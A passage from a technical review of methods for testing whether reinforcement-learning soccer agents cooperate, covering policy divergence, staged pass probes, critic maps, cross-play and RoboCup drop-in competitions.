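In an example with invented numbers, a sphere player has the ball and a teammate ahead on the left. The policy draws the forward push from a normal distribution centred on 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The program moves the teammate to the right and runs the network again, without continuing the simulation from either scene. The centre of the push falls from 0.8 to 0.3, the centre of the twist rises from 0.1 to 0.2, and the jump is unchanged. If every standard deviation is 0.5 in both scenes, each quantity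 adds its squared shift divided by $2\times0.5^2$, so the divergence is 0.5 + 0.02 + 0 = 0.52.

In the 2019 study, the program did this at every step of a match, trying 10 alternative values for each part of the observation it replaced. The ball's position affected the players most, and its influence peaked early. The influence of the other players' positions stayed level until about 5 billion training steps, then grew as teammates spread out. The teammate's position had more influence than either opponent's, and the gap widened between 5 and 20 billion steps. Liu and colleagues conclude that players learn to make use of a teammate before they pay attention to opponents.

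The 2021 humanoids developed in a similar order. After about five hours of training, Liu and colleagues found that moving the ball changed the policy 40 times as much as moving the teammate, and 700 times as much as moving either opponent. By the end of training, these ratios had fallen to less than 5 and about 10. The teammate therefore had roughly 17 times the influence of an opponent early on, and about twice as much at the end.

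These ratios are easier to interpret than the growth of the divergence. In the example, if the standard deviations fell from 0.5 to 0.25, the same shifts would give a divergence four times as large. Training usually makes players less random, and in 2019 the bonus for random behaviour shrank during training. The divergence can therefore rise even if a player adjusts to its teammate no more than before. Comparing two objects at the same point in training largely avoids this problem.

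### Sensitivity without cooperation

The divergence has no sign, so a player that always kicks towards its teammate can have the same score as one that always kicks away from it.

The 2021 reward for running at the ball also made a teammate's position matter, because only the nearer player earned it. Suppose a humanoid ran at the ball when it was nearer than its teammate and otherwise stood still. Moving the teammate would often change what it did, but moving an opponent never would. The teammate would therefore matter far more than the opponents in its scores, as in the real scores early in training, even though this player never passed. The 2019 result is less open to this objection because the reward for running at the ball did not yet depend on the teammate, though sphere players may still have kept apart to avoid spoiling each other's kicks.

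Another difficulty is that the altered scenes may never occur in play. If a teammate is nearly always upfield of the ball when its partner prepares to kick, a scene with the teammate in the team's own goal is unfamiliar to the network, whose output may then be arbitrary. In Gleave and colleagues' experiments, a runner lost to a contorted blocker, which shows how much an unfamiliar view can change a policy's behaviour without helping the player. One remedy would be to take the new positions from similar moments in real matches.

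The 2019 test also doesn't suit policies with memory, because their actions depend on the match so far. If the teammate suddenly jumps 15 metres, the memory still reflects its old position. Liu and colleagues therefore could not apply the test to their players with memory, including the one that came first in their final tournament, and tested a version without memory instead.

The humanoids all had memory, so in 2021 the researchers measured the divergence only at the first step of a game, with the memory set to a random starting state. This also makes the altered scenes more realistic, since matches begin with everyone in random positions. But the first step lasts 30 milliseconds, and usually nobody has the ball yet, so the measurement mostly concerns who goes for the ball and is weak evidence of whether a player with the ball looks for a pass.

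The humanoid's divergence also adds up the changes in all 60 numbers of its motor intention. If each number shifts by a fifth of its standard deviation, the total is 1.2. If one number shifts by a full standard deviation and the rest stay the same, the total is 0.5. Many small changes in footwork can therefore raise the divergence more than one clear change of direction.

### Staged passes

In a probe task, researchers set up a situation in which passing should help and observe how the player reacts.

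In the 2019 version, one player has the ball, both opponents stand in front of it in the middle of the pitch, and its teammate waits on the left or the right. Liu and colleagues compared two copies of the same learner, saved after 5 billion and 80 billion steps, and counted passes and interceptions in the first five seconds over 100 attempts. Their four pairs of counts appear to belong to these cases:

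| Copy and position of the teammate | Successful passes | Interceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Early, one side | 0 | 100 |
| Early, other side | 31 | 90 |
| Late, one side | 76 | 24 |
| Late, other side | 56 | 27 |

According to Liu and colleagues, the early copy always tried to dribble, wherever its teammate was. Its 31 passes were presumably accidents, perhaps because it tended to veer towards that side, so they give a baseline for how many passes a player can make without trying. The late copy passed far more often, whether its teammate was on the left or the right. A player that had only learned to kick hard to the left would have done badly with its teammate on the right, so the late copy's play very probably depended on where its teammate was. In one recorded attempt, the teammate passed the ball back.

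The counts do not show how much of the improvement came from the passer. A receiver that learned to run to wherever the ball was going would also raise the counts, and faster kicks would reduce interceptions. The two copies came from a single learner, so the result may not hold for the other 31.

The 2021 test separates the passer's part from the receiver's. The passer starts deep in its own half with the ball close by, the receiver starts near the halfway line on a randomly chosen wing, and two of the fixed evaluation opponents start near the centre. The game lasts five seconds. Liu and colleagues recorded the sideways direction of the ball when the passer first kicked it forwards, and calculated

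$$\text{probe score}=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{sign}(v_{\text{ball}})\,\operatorname{sign}(y_{\text{receiver}})\big]$$

Here $v_{\text{ball}}$ is the ball's sideways velocity and $y_{\text{receiver}}$ is the receiver's sideways position at the start. A kick scores 1 if it goes towards the receiver's side and 0 if it goes towards the other side. An attempt scores 0.5 if a defender touches the ball first or the passer kicks it backwards. A passer that ignores its teammate should average 0.5.

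The score fell below 0.5 early in training, so the passer was kicking away from its teammate slightly more often than towards it. Liu and colleagues suggest that the players were trying not to obstruct each other. At least part of the early sensitivity to the teammate may therefore have been avoidance.

By the end of training, the score had risen to 0.6, which is what a passer would get by deliberately choosing its teammate's side in one attempt out of five and picking a side at random in the other four. That is a modest effect after 76 years of simulated play. A kick counts as fully correct even if it only just goes to the correct side and never reaches the receiver. A low score would also not prove that the players cannot cooperate, because dribbling up the empty wing may sometimes be the better choice when both defenders are in the middle.

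A staged scene may also be unusually favourable to passing, because the receiver starts in open space and the defenders start in the centre. In a match, a defender may already be marking the receiver. Researchers could find moments in ordinary matches when a teammate is unmarked and count how often the player with the ball kicks towards it. Together with the pass counts described earlier, this would show whether players that can pass in the test also do so when they get the chance in a match.

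### What the critic predicts

Researchers can also use the critic to see whether training has attached a value to passing. In the same staged scene with the humanoids, Liu and colleagues gave the ball many velocities, each of which would carry it to the front left or front right within a second, and recorded the critic's estimate of future goals for each. The pass-value correlation is the correlation between this estimate and whether the ball was travelling to the receiver's side.

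The correlation was negative for roughly the first ten hours and ended between 0.2 and 0.4 for both the passer's critic and the receiver's. At that level, the ball's side accounts for about 4 to 16 per cent of the variation in the estimates. The critics had thus learned that a ball moving towards the teammate is more likely to lead to a goal, but most of the variation came from other factors, such as the ball's exact speed and direction.

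This result concerns only the part of the critic's estimate that predicts goals. In one passage of play that Liu and colleagues analysed, the reward for running at the ball made up most of the total estimate, and the goal-scoring part became significant only around the shot. A critic can therefore assign passes a high value as a source of goals while other rewards largely determine what the policy learns.

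Li and colleagues mapped the critic's estimates for one moment during a pass in a two-a-side game between copies of the MARLadona team. They moved a player or the ball to each point of an 80 by 80 grid, left the rest of the observation unchanged, and coloured each point by the critic's estimate. The ball maps show a funnel of high values towards the goal, and Li and colleagues interpret them as also showing opportunities for a pass. The player position maps show who is meant to go for the ball.

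The ball maps were almost identical for the two teammates. Li and colleagues attribute this to the team's common objective, since a good place for the ball is good for both players. But the players share a policy, and probably a critic, and they observe the same scene from different places. One would expect a single network with similar inputs to produce similar maps, whether or not the players cooperate.

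Su and colleagues made such maps for their four-legged robots on a real pitch. Against a defender scripted to walk towards the ball, the critic gave higher values to ball positions that correspond to a pass and to positions where the second attacker had moved closer to receive it. The attackers then passed and scored. This is consistent with the idea that passing works well against opponents that all chase the ball. The map for a trained defender gave high values near the attackers' goal and low values near the defender's own, a pattern that any team trained to score would learn, with or without teamwork.

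A map covers one scene, and the researchers choose which scene to publish. It also includes many positions that would never occur given the rest of the scene, and the critic may be badly wrong about them. Maps would be better evidence of cooperation if researchers made two for each of many scenes, one with the teammate on the left and one with it on the right, and subtracted one map from the other. The general attraction of the goal would cancel out, and any remaining difference would be due to the teammate.

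### Reading the players' memory

Liu and colleagues also examined what information the humanoids' memory contains. They labelled moments from 512 matches with 44 yes-or-no features, such as "teammate closest to the ball", and used 500,000 time steps for each feature. They then trained a linear classifier to predict each feature from the player's internal state and, for comparison, another from the player's raw observations over five steps. The balanced accuracies below are the average of the accuracy on "yes" cases and the accuracy on "no" cases, so guessing scores 0.50.

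| Feature | From raw observations | From internal state |
|---|---|---|
| Player itself closest to the ball | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Teammate closest to the ball | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Opponent closest to the ball | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Pass of at least 10 m | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Shot | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Teammate on the ground | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Opponent on the ground | 0.85 | 0.68 |

A linear classifier cannot easily tell from coordinates who is closest to the ball, because that requires comparing distances. The network had evidently learned during training to compute the answer and store it in a form the classifier could read easily. It had also made some information harder to read, such as whether another player had fallen over.

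It is easy to read off whether a teammate is closest to the ball, which is consistent with a team that divides up roles. But a humanoid also needed this information to predict its own reward for running at the ball. The figures for opponents are almost as high, and those are not evidence of cooperation.

The memory can also contain information that the policy does not use. Liu and colleagues found that they could better predict what would happen next in a match from the internal states of stronger players, both within one population and across training schemes. This is only a correlation, and stronger players also fall less often and keep the ball longer, which may make their matches easier to predict. A direct test would alter the part of the internal state that encodes the teammate's position and check whether the player then kicks somewhere else.

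### Measures of influence between players

Counterfactual policy divergence measures how a player responds to where its teammate is. Newer measures look at how one player's actions affect another's. Many of them build on mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\frac{P(Y\mid X)}{P(Y)}\Big]$$

The fraction compares how likely $Y$ is when $X$ is known with how likely it is when $X$ is unknown. Suppose a player kicks left or right equally often, and its teammate runs left or right equally often. If they choose independently, the mutual information is zero. If they always choose the same side, it is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. It has the same value if they always choose opposite sides, so that every pass goes astray, because mutual information, like the divergence, does not have a sign to separate helpful dependence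 from harmful dependence.

Two players' actions can also be related because both react to the ball. Tessera and colleagues therefore measure the link between two players' simultaneous actions after accounting for what each observes. They also measure how much one player's past helps predict another's present action once the second player's own past is taken into account. Across 37 scenarios, none of them soccer, they found links between simultaneous actions in 24 and links over time in 30. These counts seem inconsistent with their summary, which emphasises simultaneous links over influence through time.

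But the threshold for a link was low. Estimates of mutual information from limited data tend to be above zero even for unrelated players, so Tessera and colleagues recalculated each measure after shuffling every player's actions within an episode, and counted a link if the real value exceeded the shuffled average. That would happen about half the time if the real and shuffled data differed only by chance. They also caution that their measures show statistical dependence, not cause.

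*Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures how much one player's action reduces uncertainty about the other players' decisions. In soccer, a pass to the wing might raise the chance that the receiver runs that way from 50 to 90 per cent, which cuts the uncertainty from 0.69 to 0.33. But a bad pass that forces the receiver to chase the ball back towards its own goal could reduce uncertainty just as much.

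*MAGIC* (2026) makes this criticism of influence measures in general, since a player can strongly affect its teammates and still lower the team's return. It adds that useful influence may take time to appear, as when a run draws a defender away several seconds before a goal. Its method compares the results of a player's action over several steps with those in alternative branches. *CARGO* (2026), which concerns cooperative driving, compares a vehicle's predicted responses to different actions by another vehicle while keeping its observation fixed. It then combines this influence with the benefit to the team.

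Agents can also influence the wrong things. *Focusing Influence Mechanism for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a task in which agents have to push boxes. When the researchers rewarded joint influence on every part of the scene, the agents directed much of it at their own positions, which need no coordination, and too little at moving the boxes. A soccer measure with the same flaw could give a high score to two players that keep making each other change direction while neglecting the ball.

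These last three methods reward influence during training. A team trained this way would probably score well on the measure, so a high score would not be independent evidence that its players had learned to cooperate.

Researchers could combine the test of sensitivity with a test of benefit on an existing soccer team. Just before a player kicked, the program would save the match and continue it twice. The player would observe its teammate's real position in one continuation and a false but plausible position in the other. The teammate would behave normally in both. If the team scored from 12 per cent of attacks with the real position and 7 per cent with the false one, the player's response to its teammate would add five goals per hundred attacks. If the two rates were equal, the response would make no difference to scoring, however large the player's counterfactual policy divergence.

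## Tests that change the teammate, the team size or the simulator

Replacing a teammate for a whole match tests more than hiding its position before one kick, which affects only a single decision. It tests what a player has learned to expect of its teammate, such as where it runs and when it leaves the ball alone. Researchers can also use the same players but change how many are on the pitch, or move them to another simulator or onto real robots.

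### Replacing the teammate

A trained player normally plays beside a copy of itself or the partner it trained with. The simplest test replaces this partner with one that acts at random, which shows roughly what the player can do alone. A partner from another training run of the same method is more informative, because it runs and kicks about as well as the original but has never trained with the player.

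The measure "the pair beats its parts", introduced at the start, uses random partners. It takes the pair's gain over two random players and subtracts each member's gain with a random partner. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two random players score 2 goals per 100 games, A scores 20 with a random partner, B scores 18 with one, and A and B together score 60. The result is

$$(60-2)-(20-2)-(18-2)=24$$

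so 24 goals per 100 games come from neither player's skill alone, if skills add up.

This subtraction also has a problem when games end with the first goal, because no pair can then score more than 100 goals in 100 games. Two better players might score 70 and 65 with random partners and 98 together, which gives 96 − 68 − 63 = −35, although the pair almost never fails to score. The measure works best when goals are scarce or play continues after a goal.

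### The predator-prey study

Atif, Atif and co-workers applied this measure in the predator-prey game, a small grid world. They compared independent learners, each with its own table of action values, with central learners, in which a team keeps one table covering all 25 combinations of its two members' actions and learns from their summed reward. Each method played as predators and as prey, against itself and against the other, on grids of 5 by 5 and 8 by 8 cells. The researchers also varied the animals' relative speed and whether they could tire. They trained each of the resulting 24 combinations per grid with 10 seeds, for 200,000 episodes per seed.

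They used seven measures:

- how often the two predators went for different prey
- how often both were present at a capture
- how often they flanked a prey
- how much one predator's move revealed about the other's
- how much longer they took with a partner from another seed or a random one
- whether the pair beat its parts
- how far apart the prey kept

Seven measures in 24 combinations give 168 results per grid, some of which would probably look like teamwork by chance. The researchers therefore wrote down twelve predictions before measuring coordination in any trained agent. They also decided to count a difference only if it went the same way in at least 8 of 10 seeds, passed a significance test and reached a minimum size.

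They report results for eleven of the predictions, all on the smaller grid. Three held, one held in part, two had no support, and five had results opposite to those predicted. The researchers expected predators to coordinate more when they were slower than their prey, but predators caught prey together least often in that case. The main prediction, that trained predators would coordinate little, narrowly failed. Independent predators met the full definition of coordination in two combinations, gaining 0.009 and 0.023 captures per step over the sum of their parts. Both gains disappeared when the predators stopped making random moves, which had been a tenth of their moves.

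Central learners coordinated no better, and on the smaller grid they caught prey together less often than independent learners in all 12 comparisons. They did better in one variant, where both predators carried out the best joint action instead of each averaging over what its partner might do. With faster prey and unlimited stamina, this variant cut the time to two captures from 40.8 steps to 23.7. The pair also outperformed its individual members, but the two were together at captures no more often than random predators, so they still did not meet the definition of coordination. On the larger grid, this variant was slower than ordinary central learning in every setting.

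Another comparison reversed when the tie-breaking rule changed. In the usual code, independent learners choose the first action on the list when several have equal value, while central learners choose among them at random. With this code, matches between two independent teams on the larger grid ended sooner than matches between two central teams in five of six settings. When both methods broke ties at random, the central teams' matches ended sooner in five of six. The rule mattered so much because the agents had explored little. In more than half of their visits to a state, the highest-valued action was one they had never tried, and untried actions tend to have equal values.

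Exact ties are rare in neural networks, so soccer players are unlikely to have this problem. A closer parallel is the choice between drawing actions at random and always taking the most probable one, which may have made Qin and colleagues' teams lose their shape.

In the study's partner swap, each seed also set the positions of the obstacles, so a partner from another seed had learned on a different map. Some of the time lost with such a partner could therefore be due to the obstacles. This problem would not arise in soccer, where the pitch is the same in every run.

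### Cross-play and private conventions

A match in which teammates come from separate training runs is called cross-play. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) distinguishes swaps between runs of one method, which differ only in their seeds, from swaps between different methods. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) describes how to arrange the results from several runs in a matrix, where the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the score when the first player comes from run $i$ and the second from run $j$. The usual measure of how much players depend on having trained together is the difference between the average score on the diagonal, where both players come from the same run, and the average score off it.

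Here is an invented example, in goals per 100 games:

| First player from | Second player from run 1 | from run 2 | from run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 60 | 22 | 58 |
| Run 2 | 24 | 56 | 20 |
| Run 3 | 59 | 21 | 61 |

Teams of training partners average 59 goals, while teams of players from different runs average 34. Suppose that in runs 1 and 3 the passer always kicks to the left wing and the receiver always runs there, while in run 2 both use the right wing. Players from runs 1 and 3 would then combine almost perfectly, although they never trained together. A passer from run 2 would kick to an empty wing when paired with a receiver from run 1 or 3.

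The 22-goal gap exists because these players rely on each other, so it does not mean they lack teamwork. If they ignored their partners and their skills simply added up, the two averages would be equal, because every player counts equally in both. A faster or more accurate player would raise both by the same amount. The players share a convention unknown to a new partner, who therefore cannot join in. Dividing up roles can also fail with a new partner if both players have learned to leave the ball to the other.

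Cross-play also avoids the harm a random partner can do, because every partner in the matrix is competent. But some of the gap may still come from players getting in each other's way, which can happen without any passing.

A gap of zero is harder to interpret, because the players may ignore one another or every run may have learned the same sensible habit, such as running into open space ahead of the ball. Researchers could distinguish these cases by pairing each player with a partner trained one against one, like the baseline suggested earlier for pass counts. If the player does much worse with that partner than with strangers from other team runs, those strangers probably contribute something beyond individual skill.

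Runs of the same program can also share a convention. The predators that broke ties by stepping right did so whatever their seed, so swapping partners between seeds would not expose the habit. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* describes a stricter test, in which researchers train the same method using several different implementations, discard the implementations whose players do badly even with their own partners, and mix players from the rest.

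Training can also discourage private conventions. Other-Play (2020) changes the training objective so that players gain nothing from an arbitrary choice between equivalent options. In soccer, one could mirror the pitch at random for one of the two teammates. A rule like "always left" would then send the players to opposite wings half the time, so they would have to react to each other's positions.

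### Unfamiliar partners in a football simulator

*ZSC-Eval* (2023) tested players with unfamiliar partners in Google Research Football, using a short scenario with three attackers against a defender and a goalkeeper. The score measures how close a player comes to the performance of a policy trained specifically for those partners. Players that had trained only with copies of themselves scored 0.20 (95 per cent interval 0.14 to 0.24). Six methods designed to prepare players for unfamiliar partners, mostly by varying their training partners, scored between 0.66 and 0.81.

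The low figure shows that success with a copy is a poor guide to success with other teammates, even in a scene with only three attackers. It does not measure how well the copies play together. The differences among the other six methods are mostly too small to rank them, since their intervals overlap.

The sphere players of 2019 kept changing partners, so a private convention would have had to spread through the whole population. The humanoid clones and MARLadona's players did not have such varied partners. Li and colleagues avoided mixed teams even among the training opponents, but as a precaution rather than because of a finding. A cross-play matrix for their system would show whether this was needed.

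### Drop-in competitions with real robots

Robot soccer's own version of this test is older than most of the learned teams. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (2022) defines ad hoc teamwork as cooperating "on the fly" with others without prior coordination, such as joint training or a shared protocol. RoboCup made this a competition in which each organisation supplies a robot to play alongside unfamiliar robots from other organisations.

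*Three years of the RoboCup standard platform league drop-in player competition* (Genter, Laue and Stone, 2016) describes 38 drop-in games played between 2013 and 2015, with five identical humanoid robots on each side and entries from 30 organisations. The robots' tactics were mostly hand-written. Unlike the learned teams, the robots could send each other their positions, intended roles and planned shots in a standard format.

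A team's ranking in the main tournament was a weak guide to how well its robots played with unfamiliar teammates in the drop-in competition. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.73 in 2013, when only six teams took part, but 0.30 in 2014 and 0.36 in 2015. The same Australian team won the main tournament in 2014 and 2015 but finished ninth in both drop-in competitions. Its strength may have come partly from what the article calls "locker-room agreements", plans that teammates settle before a match. But each robot played only six to eight drop-in games, and nine other robots affected every result. Goal difference alone was so unreliable that the organisers added scores from human judges.

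The best drop-in players did not make a good team either. The top five played the champions as an all-star team after the 2014 and 2015 competitions, and lost 4–2 and 5–0. In the 2015 match, several of them kept going for the ball at once. Genter and colleagues suggest that these robots had been programmed not to rely much on teammates, which helped when they played with unreliable strangers but hurt when they played with capable ones. Very few robots tried to pass in any of the three years. The robot that came fifth in 2015 used no information from its teammates and just looked for the ball and kicked it.

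In the simulated humanoid league, the link with normal results was stronger. MacAlpine's *Evaluating Ad Hoc Teamwork* gives rank correlations of 0.58, 0.79 and 0.73 for the same three years. The link was probably stronger because the drop-in score there, a player's average goal difference, mostly rewarded players that walked and kicked well.

### Subtracting skill from drop-in results

MacAlpine and Stone (2017), in *Evaluating Ad Hoc Teamwork Performance in Drop-In Player Challenges*, tried to remove skill from that score. First, every player type competes as a full team of copies against every other type. This gives an average goal difference, $\text{relSkill}(a,b)$, for each pair. With $N$ types and $K$ players a side, the expected drop-in result of type $a$ is

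$$\text{skill}(a)=\frac{1}{K(N-1)}\sum_{b\neq a}\text{relSkill}(a,b)$$

The division by $K$ accounts for one player being only $1/K$ of a mixed team. The teamwork score is the player's actual average goal difference in mixed teams minus this expectation.

To check the measure, the researchers built players whose teamwork they already knew. They limited five versions of one player to between 60 and 100 per cent of its top walking speed, then made a second set of five that went for the ball even when an unfamiliar teammate was closer. The second set behaved normally beside copies of themselves, so their skill values matched those of the first. The fastest version beat the slower ones by 0.24, 0.78, 1.36 and 1.73 goals. With ten players in the pool and five a side, its expected result is 2 × 4.11 / 45, or 0.183. In 1,260 mixed games, the fastest normal player averaged 0.204 and the fastest intrusive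 one 0.109. Subtracting the expected result gives teamwork scores of 0.021 and −0.074. All five normal players scored above all five intrusive ones.

The measure becomes misleading when skills differ more. A player limited to 40 per cent of top speed got the highest teamwork score, 0.44, though its teamwork had not changed. One slow player among four faster ones probably reduces its team's performance by much less than a fifth of the reduction caused by five slow players. MacAlpine and Stone corrected for this by adding reference players with the same teamwork but different speeds, and comparing the other players with them.

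They then applied the corrected score to the ten programs released after the 2015 simulated competition. Their own university's team, UT Austin Villa, came first with 0.375, and seven of the ten programs scored below zero. Most of the players with low uncorrected scores interfered with teammates on the way to the ball, while UT Austin Villa's program deliberately avoids them. The score may therefore mostly measure how well players keep out of their teammates' way, which is useful but much more basic than passing.

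If applied to a learned team, this method would also count the team's private conventions as skill. Five copies of an agent that pass well to one another would beat other teams by more, which would raise their expected result. With unfamiliar teammates their passes would often fail, so the method would rate agents from the most cooperative team as the worst teammates.

### Learning to play beside strangers

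Other researchers train a single player to adapt to whoever its teammates are. The usual test is half field offense, a version of RoboCup 2D in which one side only attacks and the other only defends. In *Learning to Cooperate with Completely Unknown Teammates* (2022), the learner attacks with one teammate against two opponents. The teammate is one of five types, based on programs from past RoboCup teams. The learner observes 12 numbers, including the width of the opening for a pass and how clear a view of the goal its teammate has. The opponents always follow the same strategy, so changes in the result can be traced to the teammate.

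*Knowledge-based Reasoning and Learning under Partial Observability in Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2023) uses teammates from HELIOS, Gliders, Cyrus and two other RoboCup teams, and includes a larger version with four attackers against five defenders. Its player combines logical rules about the game with learned models of how the others behave. In *Cooperating with Unknown Teammates in Complex Domains* (2015), Barrett and Stone instead learn a policy for each past teammate and reuse these policies to adapt quickly to a new one. Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues later tested this approach with seven unfamiliar teams.

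Zero-shot coordination, which cross-play usually measures, does not allow a player to change its policy when it meets a new partner. In practice, the distinction between fixed and adaptive play is not sharp, because a fixed network with memory can still respond to what it has seen of that partner during the match.

To test directly whether a learner adjusts to its teammate, researchers could play the policy learned for teammate X beside teammate Y, and the policy learned for Y beside X, against the same defenders. If each policy scores more with its own teammate, the learner has adapted to something specific about that teammate, and the size of the advantage measures how much the adaptation helped.

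### More players than in training

Changing the number of players tests whether a team's habits depend on its size. Li and colleagues found that MARLadona's players, trained with up to three a side, still passed to one another in games of up to eleven a side, though they also crowded together. Their passing therefore did not depend on having exactly two teammates.

Some of the crowding may come from limits on what the players could observe. In the larger games, each player took account of only the five nearest teammates and opponents, and its count of active players never went above three. The player with the ball therefore could not see a player on the far wing. Crowding can also come from habits that work in a small team but not in a large one. If each player went for the ball a third of the time regardless of the others, an average of one would go in a team of three and nearly four in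 a team of eleven.

The larger games were between copies of one policy, so they do not show how strong the players are. Researchers could instead test the same players against one outside opponent in three-, five- and eleven-a-side games, counting passes and measuring crowding at each size.

Smit's comparison, described earlier, was more direct. A team trained with 22 players on the pitch did better in full games than one trained with four. It averaged 0.62 over 500 games, with a standard error of about 0.02, so luck in those games cannot explain the difference. However, Smit used only the best training run of each kind.

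Unfamiliar amounts of information are unlikely to be the main reason the team trained with four players did badly in full games. Its players had never observed more than three others in training, but the team did about as badly when Smit showed each player only three of the others. Maps of the players' positions suggest another reason. The midfielders and attackers trained in small games soon left their positions to charge at the ball, while those trained in full games stayed closer to where they had started.

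In a two-a-side game, chasing the ball may be the right tactic. A team could cooperate well at that size without knowing how to share a pitch among eleven, so poor results in the larger game are weak evidence about its teamwork in the smaller one. Smit evaluated the teams only in full games. Entering the 22-player team in two-a-side games would show whether its habits are better in general or only suit a crowded pitch.

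### Unfamiliar positions, real robots and other simulators

Su and colleagues tested their four-legged robots from unfamiliar starting positions, still in simulation. Two attackers played 1,000 games in each condition against a defender scripted to walk towards the ball:

| Starting positions | Attackers' win rate |
|---|---|
| All as in training | 89.2% |
| Defender placed in a larger area | 81.9% |
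| Attackers placed in a larger area | 68.9% |

The attackers lost more when their own arrangement changed than when the defender's did. Their passing may have relied on starting a certain distance apart, or the robot nearest the ball may have had a harder approach or a worse shooting angle. Moving only the second attacker would help distinguish these explanations.

The group also ran the policies, without further training, on three real robots on a 10 by 8 metre pitch. Each robot located itself with a laser scanner and broadcast its position, but not its plans. These broadcasts replaced the positions the simulator had provided. Besides the pass and goal against a ball-chasing defender mentioned earlier, the group recorded a game in which a person replaced the second attacker, received a pass from the robot and scored.

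The goal scored with a human teammate is an informal substitution test. The robot passed to a partner that moved quite differently from a copy of itself, so its passing did not depend entirely on a convention that only its copies share. But a person can run to wherever the ball goes, which would make almost any forward kick look like a pass. Su and colleagues give no win rates or pass counts for the real games, so these examples show that the behaviour can transfer to real robots but not how often it does.

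MARLadona's players did worse in a preliminary test in a simulator for humanoid Nao robots. They moved and positioned themselves much as before, but their kicks transferred poorly. MARLadona's cylinders can strike the ball in any direction whenever it is close enough, while the humanoids lack that continuous control. A receiver may run to the right place and wait for a pass its partner cannot make. Counting completed passes would then make it look as if the team play had disappeared, even though the problem was the kicking.
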